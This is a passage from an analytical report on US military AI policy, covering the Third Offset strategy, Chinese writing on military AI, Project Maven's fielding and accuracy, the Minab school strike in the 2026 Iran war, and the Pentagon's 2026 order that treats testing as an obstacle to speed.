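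The Pentagon also set up new ways to get technology. The Strategic Capabilities Office, created in 2012, looked for new uses for existing weapons, such as having fighters release swarms of small drones in flight. A new office in Silicon Valley let companies bring ideas to the Pentagon, and officials tried investing through In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' venture capital firm. Work complained that disclosure rules for outside advisers made it hard to bring in industry experts as the Pentagon had in 1973. He said that clearing one person would take 19 months, and the meeting would then have to be public.

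None of this shows that the Pentagon dropped tests or fielded weapons early to beat China. In its first years the Third Offset consisted mainly of studies and experiments, so there was little to field. The stronger sign of trouble is that Work wanted demonstrations both to show the Pentagon whether its ideas worked and to convince rivals that an attack would fail. NZ Herald quotes his formula, "reveal for deterrence" and "conceal for war-fighting advantage". An official who needs a demonstration to impress Beijing has a reason to choose easy conditions, which makes the demonstration less informative for the Pentagon.

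Work said he wanted competitors to wonder what was "behind the black curtain". But this concealment may also lead a rival to overestimate US capabilities, as Soviet analysts did with Assault Breaker, and speed up its own programme.

The name "Third Offset" never became popular. Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), a transcript of a December event, records Work joking that only he and his host liked it. He also admitted that nobody knew where the strategy would lead, because the United States now had two competitors and could not choose one field to dominate. DeBiase wrote in April 2017 that the army's chief of staff did not yet know what direction the army should take with the Third Offset.

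Work left office in July 2017, and the Pentagon soon stopped using the label. The National Defense Strategy of January 2018 made competition with China and Russia the priority and promised broad investment in military AI, but did not mention a Third Offset. The new priority partly matched Work's aims. According to an interview in Small Wars Journal (2025), he thought the Pentagon had lost the competitive habits of the Cold War and wanted to restore them. Work's most concrete legacy was Project Maven, an AI programme for finding targets that began in 2017.

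### Technology that a rival can also buy

Perry had counted on a lasting lead in electronics, but Work compared the new competition to the years between the world wars, when the major powers all had access to tanks, radios and aircraft, and the advantage went to whoever combined them best.

Work attributed the change mainly to companies such as Google and Facebook, which were now developing the important technology and selling it around the world. He slightly exaggerated the contrast with the Cold War, since the Second Offset already drew on an electronics industry that served mostly civilians. The larger difference is that China, unlike the Soviet Union, also has such an industry.

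The assistant defence secretary for research, Stephen Welby, defined an offset strategy in 2016 as a move towards a field where the United States has a "significant and sustainable advantage". Work expected the advantage to be temporary, and a 2016 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the Pentagon's National Defense University, predicted the same because Russia and China were also investing. Work was willing to accept "fast followers" as long as the United States stayed ahead of them. He also wanted the United States to develop and buy weapons faster.

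When a lead is short, a long test seems to use up too much of it. But a short lead is also worth less than a lasting one, which strengthens the case for testing in the earlier example of two rivals. Work more readily drew the conclusion about lost time than the one about the lead's lower value, although he used it to argue for faster purchasing and did not propose skipping tests.

Tomes (2015), in *Trading Space and Time in the Cold War Offset Strategy*, worried that the Pentagon was repeating earlier efforts. Work had proposed updated versions of Cold War ideas, including a successor to Assault Breaker called Raid Breaker, and Tomes noted that a Pentagon panel had already tried a similar update in 1994. He also saw that one round of investment could lead to another, because if the United States prepares to strike quickly, its rivals find ways around those strikes and the Pentagon has to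 invest again. China developed long-range missiles partly in response to American precision weapons, and the Third Offset was a response to those missiles.

### How Chinese writers read the strategy

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study, examines the Chinese side of this exchange. The researchers searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title and found 140, published between 1988 and 2022 and totalling more than 800,000 characters. They read every article and used software to count words and mentions of countries. Most of the writers worked for military institutes, universities or companies, and they included officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics.

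The earliest article, from 1988, was about AI software to support military decisions. Its author, Qian Xiaojiang, cited rapid American progress and urged China to have "some sense of urgency". The subject then attracted little interest until 2015. The number of articles rose after Hagel's announcement and again after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. That year the White House also published two reports on AI. In July 2017 the Chinese government issued its own national AI plan, which outside analysts found strikingly similar to the American reports.

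Ninety of the 140 articles mentioned the United States, which came up as a point of comparison more often than all the other countries combined. Wang Li, an engineer at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the United States had released the Third Offset to widen the gap with possible opponents, and concluded that China urgently needed to catch up. Other writers thought China was also behind Israel and Russia in putting AI to practical military use.

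These Chinese writers thought the Pentagon had a much firmer plan than it did. A 2020 article dated the Third Offset to 2016 and grouped it with the White House research plan, a road map for unmanned vehicles and projects for swarms and intelligent missiles, as if they were parts of one programme. In 2016, however, Work was saying that the strategy had no endpoint. Soviet analysts had made the same kind of mistake about Assault Breaker, but they were interpreting real missile tests, while the Chinese writers were reacting mainly to speeches and published documents.

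The study's evidence has limits, some of which the researchers point out. All the articles were public, so they do not give the Chinese military's official position or reveal its secret work. People who write about military AI also tend to favour it. Engineers at defence companies benefit if officials believe that China is behind, so some of the alarm may have been meant to attract funding. Word counts measure how much attention the writers paid to the United States, not how much the United States influenced what China bought. Fifty of the articles did not mention the United States.

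The researchers conclude that Chinese writers admired American AI and hoped to narrow the gap, while many Americans believed China had already won. The articles they studied end in 2022, before generative AI changed the competition, so Chinese officers may rate their position differently today.

### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers describe three stages of military modernization. Mechanization gave armed forces tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatization linked these with computers and networks and made precision strikes possible, much as the Second Offset did for the United States. The third stage, which they call intelligentized warfare, uses AI throughout weapons, command and planning. In *An extract from the chapter AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*, Work describes a similar idea, "algorithmic warfare", as the next step in the development of battle networks.

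Hu Xiaofeng, of the Chinese military's National Defence University, argued in 2016 that adopting AI was more urgent than mechanizing or building networks had been. He reasoned that a country that is late to mechanize can buy new equipment, and one that is late to build networks can still catch up gradually, but one that falls behind in AI may never do so because "war may not give you time to catch up".

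Hu's argument is a strong reason to race, and it differs from Work's. Work wanted the United States to move quickly because he expected any lead to be short, whereas Hu feared that a Chinese deficit might be permanent. They cannot both be right about the same technology, because if followers copy quickly, as Work expected, China had less to fear from being late. Hu's claim is most convincing for a war fought entirely before the follower catches up.

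Hu wrote that China could not be eager for quick success but could not sit still either. Li Hao and Du Yanbo were more critical in a 2022 article. They warned against reforming the military on the basis of a vague understanding of AI and a great deal of imagination, and thought that introducing AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Other writers acknowledged problems with safety and reliability but considered military AI necessary. Some expected wars in which machines kill people automatically.

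Such caution was rare among the 140 articles, most of which called for urgent action. Doubts may be more common among Chinese officers than in these articles, since officers with no enthusiasm for AI had less reason to write about it.

### What China has planned and built

In its 2017 national plan, the Chinese government set out to make the country an AI superpower by 2030. The plan named command and decision-making, military simulation and defence equipment as uses for AI, and made cooperation between military and civilian developers one of six main tasks. It therefore included commercial industry from the beginning, while the Pentagon was trying to reach American companies through a new office in Silicon Valley. But the plan only stated intentions, and Chinese writers of these years complained that military AI was lagging well behind civilian AI.

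China had a weapon that chose its own targets long before Hagel's speech, and Israel, not the United States, had led the way in developing it. In the 1990s China bought the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches an area for enemy radars and destroys any it finds without human approval. Scharre reports that China has since copied the design to make its own version. The Harpy needs no modern AI because radar signals are far easier to recognise than a soldier or a truck.

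In September 2025, the Chinese military paraded uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and large underwater vehicles through Beijing. The parade showed that China had built the hardware and wanted other countries to see it, but not how much the machines can do without a human operator or how often they fail. It was weaker evidence of performance than the final Assault Breaker trial, in which the weapons at least had to find a tank.

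China may also be learning from other countries' wars. It has not fought a major war since 1979, so its forces have little combat data of their own for training AI and little recent experience of weapons failing under fire. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge, and that AI methods tried in battle are spreading. They also think arms-race dynamics are already visible. They judge the likely direction of such effects, but not their size. Russian experience in Ukraine could show Chinese engineers which ideas work despite jamming, but not whether a Chinese system works when Chinese troops use it.

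### A reaction, or China's own course?

The timing suggests that China was reacting to the United States. Chinese writers had largely ignored the subject for 27 years and took it up after the Third Offset appeared. They quoted American documents and borrowed American ideas, and the Chinese government published its plan less than a year after the White House reports.

But AI also improved suddenly in 2015 and 2016. The most cited of the 140 articles is about AlphaGo, which a company had built to play a board game. AlphaGo would have impressed Chinese officers even if Hagel had never given his speech, and it drew wide public interest to AI in China, which a Pentagon strategy could hardly have done. Some Chinese AI programmes also began before 2016. The government wanted AI for its economy at least as much as for its army, and the military had been modernising in its own stages for years.

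China would almost certainly have built military AI without the Third Offset, but the American strategy probably made the work more urgent and gave its supporters an argument for funding. An earlier American offset had similarly sharpened existing Soviet ideas, but China, unlike the Soviet Union, has had the money and the electronics industry to act on such ideas.

The Lancaster researchers think that American talk of a Chinese lead in turn encouraged the Biden administration to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Each government was responding to a fear that it was behind, though they could not both be right. A security dilemma can grow this way even if neither side plans to attack.

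### Does China test less?

Some reasoning but very little direct evidence supports the belief that China will field military AI with less testing. Those who hold it often start from Work's hypothesis, but he was discussing how much authority rivals would give to machines and did not say they would skip tests. The Lancaster researchers, following Scharre, warn that any state in a race might shorten the testing of AI weapons to gain an advantage, but they give no Chinese example.

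The best argument for the belief is that China publishes nothing like DOT&E's reports and has no public auditor like GAO. A Chinese mistake like the Sergeant York could therefore stay hidden for years, and officers who had promised progress would have a motive to hide it.

China's military may test its weapons carefully but keep the results secret. Its leaders have reason to test carefully, because they guard their control over the armed forces closely and would not want weapons that behave unpredictably. The United States also weakened its case that it tests more rigorously when it cut its testing office's civilian staff in 2025. Comparing the two countries would require knowing how many tests each runs and how realistic and independent those tests are, and outsiders don't have this information for China.

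Even if the belief is correct, it is a poor reason for the United States to test less. In the two-rival example, the value at which rushing becomes worthwhile is the same whether or not the rival has tested, and a rival's haste does not make one's own untested weapon any safer. News that a rival was rushing could change the decision if officials feared falling behind more than they valued being ahead, because they would then have more to lose by taking time to test.

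The three questions therefore have only partial answers for China. Its military does not publish test plans, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has dropped a test. The open articles do not identify an AI system that entered service before testing was finished. Up to 2022 they described slow progress as a problem, which is hard to reconcile with a military that was rushing AI into use. Rivalry with the United States clearly gave China a reason to hurry, but commercial progress in AI, the government's economic plans and the military's earlier modernisation could explain much of the same activity.

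## Project Maven: AI for finding targets, 2017 to 2026

Project Maven grew out of the Third Offset and began in April 2017 as a Pentagon team of six people who wanted software to analyze drone video. By 2026 its main product, an AI decision-support system, was helping American commanders choose and strike thousands of targets in Iran. Such systems find, rank or recommend targets or actions, and a human makes the decision.

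Much about Maven is secret, including its budget, and the project has long been exempt from freedom of information requests (Kraus 2026). Kraus's article, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews the fullest account of the project, a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson based on hundreds of interviews. He praises the book but warns that insiders may sometimes have given Manson a selective account.

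### From a sensor image to a strike

Maven Smart System is the software platform that Palantir, a data company, built for Project Maven. It gathers drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents on one map, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.

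Algorithms search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst then accepts or corrects the label. When a user selects a target, the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and compares them by time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that this had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving the data between them by hand.

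Since late 2024 the platform has also used Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask for lists of radar stations or missile batteries ranked by importance. After a strike, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

A commander still decides whether to strike, but people do less of the work leading up to that decision. Manson watched soldiers developing the system in 2023 and 2024 and counted six points in their decision cycle that involved people. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that with Maven, computers were replacing people at three of those points and a person only supervised at one. One officer in the book describes approving the algorithm's findings in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A person who approves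 suggestions at that pace may stop checking them, a habit researchers call automation bias.

### Why the founders were in a hurry

Robert Work founded the project with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wrote that the Pentagon had to "move much faster" on AI to keep its advantages over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". The team's first task was much narrower, to help analysts with drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State by adding algorithms to existing programmes in 90-day sprints. Work listed data labelling, computing power and integration as steps, but no operational test, although he sent the memo to the director of operational test and evaluation (DOT&E).

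Work chose the project when the Pentagon was looking for AI that would help it prepare for a possible war with China, Manson said in an interview (Bateman and Manson 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). He feared that China and Russia together had more people and industry, and concluded, as offset arguments usually do, that the United States had to be first with new weapons. Manson suspects that American officials partly invented the fear of Chinese military AI to justify their own programme, since American documents discussed the subject before Chinese military ones did.

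Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven from 2017 to 2021, also spoke of a race. "We are in an AI arms race," he told a conference in 2017, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. But as evidence he cited the big internet companies' heavy investment in AI.

Other motives for Maven had little to do with rivals. The military was recording far more video than it could watch, and Allen (2017) reported that a team working around the clock could use only a fraction of one drone's data. Cukor was also angry about the poor intelligence tools he had used in Afghanistan.

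In Manson (2026), *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Cukor justifies skipping long trials by arguing that the software would get better, and soldiers would learn to trust it, only if they used unfinished versions in real wars. This argument does not depend on the United States having a rival.

### Six months to the field

Congress provided money in June 2017, and the first algorithms reached users in early December. A few days into the trial, they identified people, vehicles and buildings correctly about 60% of the time, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). Just over a week into the trial, after six software updates, the figure was about 80%. The team had trained the software on archived video from the Middle East, but the trial location had more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals.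 This supports Cukor's theory, because a laboratory test on the archived video would have missed the problem and the field trial quickly reduced it.

In December 2017, Allen wrote that analysts were giving the software strong praise, but Manson later found that the first unit to receive it, a special operations force in Somalia, thought it useless and disconnected it. The algorithms processed each video frame separately, so their labels flickered on and off, and they sometimes identified clouds as school buses. Manson's account is more convincing because the project's leaders had just promised to reach a war zone by the end of the year.

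Kraus also reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Both this and the 80% figure could be true if they measure different things. Suppose a video contains 100 vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also labels 100 rocks and shadows as vehicles. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but 100 of its 180 detections, or 56%, are wrong. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless its source explains whether it measures the share of vehicles found or the share of detections that are correct.

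Manson told Hendrix that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would cause less of a stir and partly because one member knew a commander there. Choosing Somalia reduced the political damage a mistake could do, but not the danger to people there. Cukor would not break the law to get the software into use, but he did not much mind breaking policy.

The risk was modest while Maven only labelled video that analysts were also watching. According to Allen, experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a task where lives were not at stake and occasional failures would do little harm. Cukor said publicly that AI would not select targets "any time soon", but Manson found that he and his supporters had intended to use it for targeting from the beginning. The low stakes of the first task are no evidence that the software was ready for targeting.

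### How accurate is Maven?

Only scattered figures are public. Several come from Manson's book, as cited in the review *Point, click, destroy* (2026). The comparison with human analysts comes from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, which Air Force Times repeats.

| Period | What was measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Objects identified correctly | 60%, then about 80% | Government Executive |
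| First deployment, Somalia | Detections that were wrong | More than half | Kraus |
| Before the war in Ukraine | Success rate of the same models in two countries | 70% in Afghanistan, 30% in the Philippines | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Reported in 2024 | Objects identified correctly | Maven about 60%, human analysts 84%; Maven under 30% in bad weather | Air Force Times |
| "Long after" first use in Ukraine | False detections | Ten per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

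These figures show that accuracy in one setting is a poor guide to accuracy in another. They do not show a trend, because the tasks and places differ. Models trained to detect people against dry ground failed against jungle, and in Ukraine they struggled with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. At ten false detections per square kilometre, a search of an area 10 kilometres by 10 would give analysts 1,000 false targets to reject.

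Maven's main advantage is speed. In one case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the area of a planned drone strike. When the team ran the same video through Maven, the software detected him in less than a second. Maven could therefore protect civilians as well as find targets, if people use it to look for civilians.

The best-known exercise result also concerns speed. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which many considered the most efficient in American history. The corps needed about 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000. CSIS, which quotes this result, says the system has improved dramatically since then. It gives no error rate for either cell and no later accuracy figure, so the smaller cell may have made more mistakes.

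The corps had been testing Maven since 2020, and its soldiers used the system in exercises and reported problems directly to the developers. This trial was much more realistic than any that Assault Breaker received, but it was not independent, because the corps was also promoting the system and helping to develop it. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study based on interviews with the soldiers and contractors, lists flexibility about risk and leaders willing to champion the programme among the reasons for its success.

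### From video analysis to targeting

Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018. That year, employees at Google, one of Maven's first contractors, protested against working on the project, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Cukor turned to Palantir, whose prototype became Maven Smart System.

The system first played a large role in targeting after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The 18th Airborne Corps used it to send Ukrainian forces "points of interest", a phrase that avoided saying the United States was choosing targets. Each gave the slightly imprecise location of a possible target, its elevation and the time. The corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. The algorithms performed poorly at first, so engineers gathered new images and retrained them overnight. The engineers eventually kept about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms.

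All the American armed services now use Maven, and NATO bought its own version in 2025. The American system had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. Maven's largest use in combat began with the war on Iran. Nine days after the war started, on 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, the normal status for a major purchase, with formal approval and its own place in the budget.

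### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Manson cites an official who said the United States could once hit fewer than 100 targets a day, and that computer vision raised this to 1,000 and language models to 5,000.

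It is unclear how much AI contributed to the first day's total. Manson told Hendrix that the total could have been reached without AI, and planners can prepare strikes on buildings long before a war. However, Central Command said that AI had cut some steps from hours or days to seconds. Claude's role is also unclear. The Decoder writes that the model suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But officials told The New York Times (2026) that it does not create targets directly but works with Maven to pick out points of interest, and Manson's reporting supports their description.

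The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 320 a day after the first day, far below the 5,000 a day that Maven can reportedly support. By July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

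Cooper says that people make the final decision on every strike. The military has not disclosed the facts needed to judge how carefully they decide. Manson would want to know how long officers spend on each decision and how many sources they use to confirm a target.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to the television station KEYT.

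The school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International study of satellite images described by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had a website and was active on social media.

The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026. Investigators had given their findings to Central Command in April, and an official told KEYT that the later delay was due to further investigation, which was needed because the failures went back years. Cooper said in May that the inquiry was nearly over, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from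 probe of Iran school strike*. The explanations so far therefore come from leaks, and the officials responsible may want to blame another office or a contractor.

The most consistent finding is that the military's outdated record of the site still described the school as part of the base. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note, but the people preparing the strike did not see it because the systems were not connected.

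Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence before the deadly strike on a school in Minab, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The targeting platform displayed such alerts. The Pentagon had cut its centre for protecting civilians from 40 staff to nine during 2025, The Intercept (2026) reported. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in May 2026 that such cuts had left the United States unable to protect civilians adequately, according to an earlier article in The Intercept (2026).

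Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause of the deadly school strike in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who also blamed people and old data. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the unreleased Pentagon review lists reliance on Palantir's system as one cause, along with old intelligence and staff cuts.

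These accounts are compatible, since officers can rely too much on software that works as designed. None of these reports describes an algorithm mistaking one kind of building for another, so Maven's accuracy at recognising objects probably made little difference. If the platform warned users that a record was old, it did part of what it should have done. But its designers could also have made it block such a target until somebody had checked it. Leaving that check to the user was a choice about software design as well as procedure.

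A thousand strikes in a day leave little time to check each one. But the school was a fixed site, and the United States had a part in choosing when the war began, so officers could have checked it in the weeks before. If the CNN report is right, the haste that caused the harm came while planners were drawing up the target list.

Faster targeting still makes bad records more dangerous. If one record in 200 is seriously wrong, a military that strikes 100 targets a day acts on a bad record every two days on average, and one that strikes 1,000 acts on five a day. Larry Lewis, who advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up these errors.

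American forces have also made such errors without Maven. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and in 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Some of Maven's developers think it could have prevented the Kabul deaths. Whether AI reduces civilian deaths overall depends partly on which features militaries ask for, and Lewis says they rarely ask for ones that protect civilians.

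An operational test could have examined the weakness that seems to have mattered in Minab by putting outdated records into a large target list, giving ordinary officers a realistic deadline and counting how many of those records they caught. DOT&E's 2024 rules for testing AI require trials of the software together with its operators, but no published result shows whether anyone ran such a trial on Maven.

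### Did rivalry put Maven into use too early?

The Maven team tested with users as it went along, and Work's memo included no plan for an operational test. The Pentagon may therefore have had no planned test to cancel, and no source reports that it cancelled one.

The Pentagon fielded Maven before testing was finished, as Cukor intended. The system was weakly tested in 2017. By 2026 American officers knew much more about it from years of exercises and the war in Ukraine, but the public record contains no independent operational test of the platform with Claude added. The Pentagon has also fallen out with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude and plans to replace it, so tests with Claude would be a poor guide to how officers work with its replacement.

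Competition with China helps explain why Work wanted AI quickly and why he later got the money for it. It does less to explain how the AI was first fielded, which owed more to Cukor's theory of software, his impatience with the bureaucracy and the large volume of drone video. Companies had an interest too, and Manson credits Maven with reviving Palantir's business at the Pentagon.

Rivalry explains even less about the strikes of February 2026. Hegseth had ordered an "AI-first" approach that January, but Maven was already in use throughout the forces. Iran was not about to field a similar system first. Like the JSTARS radar in 1991, Maven had its largest use in a war, and this time the commanders also wanted to hit as many targets as possible in a day.

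## The Pentagon's 2026 order to speed up military AI

Seven weeks before the war on Iran, Hegseth made speed the official policy for every kind of military AI, from targeting software to office chatbots. He asked for rapid deployment and listed testing among the obstacles to it, whereas Work had called the Third Offset a hypothesis and asked for experiments. Hegseth's order puts the reasoning behind a racing incentive in writing, so readers can compare that reasoning with what the Pentagon did next and with its other reasons to hurry.

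### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth signed *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) on 9 January 2026, using the Pentagon's new official name. The six-page memorandum went to the department's senior leaders and the commanders of American forces around the world. It was one of three coordinated memoranda that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hegseth followed them with a speech on 12 January. He wanted an "AI-first" military, in which officials would redesign each job the way they would have designed it if today's AI had already existed.

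He began with seven projects. Several of them use AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own.

| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat | Elite units and technology companies try out ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | Combat | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Combat | Better simulations, with faster feedback to developers and commanders |
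| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | General use | Commercial AI models for all three million personnel |
| Enterprise Agents | General use | A method for building AI agents quickly and securely for office work |

Each project has a single leader, who reports progress every month to the deputy secretary and the Pentagon's head of research. The first demonstration with users was due within six months, by 9 July. Each service, command and agency had 30 days to name at least three more projects to follow at the same pace.

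Hegseth also told the Pentagon's chief AI office to arrange with suppliers for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. He made this a primary criterion for buying models, arguing that the military could not work with ones that were months or years old. Suppose a supplier releases a new model every 90 days and a realistic trial takes 60. If the military waits for the trial, its users always have a model between 60 and 150 days old. If it deploys each model after 30 days, the model in use is between 30 and 120 days old, but the trial results are not available for the first 30 of its 90 days in use.

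The AI office had to measure how quickly each project deployed its systems. It also had to measure how much people used them and how they affected missions, and projects would keep or lose their money largely on the basis of those figures. Hegseth did not ask for a count of failures. Some failures would show up in the mission figures, but a manager whose budget depends on usage has much the same reason to postpone a hard test as the V-22's managers had.

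He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials should remove, along with rules on data sharing, contracting, hiring and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. Officials were to weigh risks as if the country were at war. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly under the head of research can waive any requirement not set by law. The head of research has also overseen the chief AI office since August 2025, so the official responsible for delivering the AI also runs the board that can waive the rules on it. Congress made the weapons testing office independent in 1983 to avoid that arrangement.

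Hegseth justified all this by claiming that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean how well a system does what its makers and users intend. He also gave no estimate of either risk, and which is greater depends heavily on how the AI is used. In the two-rival example, where an accident meant a loss of 30, fielding early was the better choice once being first was worth more than 5.4. If a mistake by an office chatbot means a loss of only 1, the threshold falls to 0.18 and almost any benefit justifies haste. If a mistake by an agent that helps to choose targets means a loss of 300, the threshold rises to 54. Hegseth's claim could easily be right about GenAI.mil and wrong about Agent Network, but he applied it to both.

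### A race without an offset

Hegseth used the word "race" five times, once in the phrase "AI arms race". He did not use the word "offset" or name China. He wanted to invest in America's "asymmetric advantages", which he listed as computing power, new models, entrepreneurs, capital markets and data from two decades of military operations.

This resembles Perry's advice in 1978 to compete where the United States was stronger. But Perry offered technology to make up for the Soviet lead in tanks, while Hegseth wrote that the military had to build on its own lead over its adversaries and mentioned no shortage that AI had to fill. By a strict definition, the memorandum contains race framing but no offset framing.

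Of the three hypotheses about why offset framing might shorten testing, necessity cannot explain the memorandum, since Hegseth described no gap in the country's defences. The fear that a lead will not last fits much better. He expected military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future", and in such a race no lead is safe enough to allow a pause for a long trial. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes risks when it sees a competitor close behind, but Hegseth did not say who the competitor was or how close.

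### The safeguards that remained

The board cannot waive a law, so the duties Congress created in the 1980s still apply. A major weapon needs an independent evaluation before full-rate production, although the office responsible for that evaluation lost most of its civilian staff in 2025.

These laws were written for missiles, aircraft and guns. A new language model on a military network hardly counts as a major weapon under them, and the rules that do apply are mostly Pentagon policy, which the board can waive. The testing office's 2024 manual on AI does not cover generative AI, which Hegseth wanted deployed within 30 days. Other testing policies also lacked detail before his order. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* reports that GAO found in December 2025 that the Pentagon's policy on digital engineering did not describe specific ways to apply good testing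 practice, and that the services' own policies added little.

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires controls that trained operators can easily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Some weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive calls for realistic testing.

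The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. It is hard to judge how strict the senior review is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, that no weapon had yet needed the review. In August 2023 an official said that reviews had begun under the new version but that the details were secret.

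The directive had two weaknesses as a check on the January order. It is a policy, so a defence secretary can change it, and the board's power over requirements not set by law seems broad enough to include it. It also covers only weapons that select and attack targets themselves, while software such as Maven formally leaves the choice to a person. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole process of finding and striking a target as a weapon system. That would bring much more software under the directive, including some of what Agent Network is meant to build.

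President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the pending update as a chance to tighten definitions, because officials and experts routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

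### What followed the order

The public evidence of progress on the seven projects mostly concerns GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025, a month before Hegseth's order. All six armed services received access, at first to a version of Google's Gemini. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the head of research, said it could draft a yearly report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). He gave no figure for how many errors the staff had to correct. Soldier Systems Daily (2026) reported that by the autumn the chief AI office had become the Super Intelligence Office, with a mission to make the military "SI-First".

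The president's directive of 5 June, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), extended the policy beyond the Pentagon. It went to 15 senior officials, including the heads of the CIA and the FBI, and replaced a Biden administration memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The new memorandum also told agencies to protect advanced models and data centres from foreign adversaries while working more closely with AI companies (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026).

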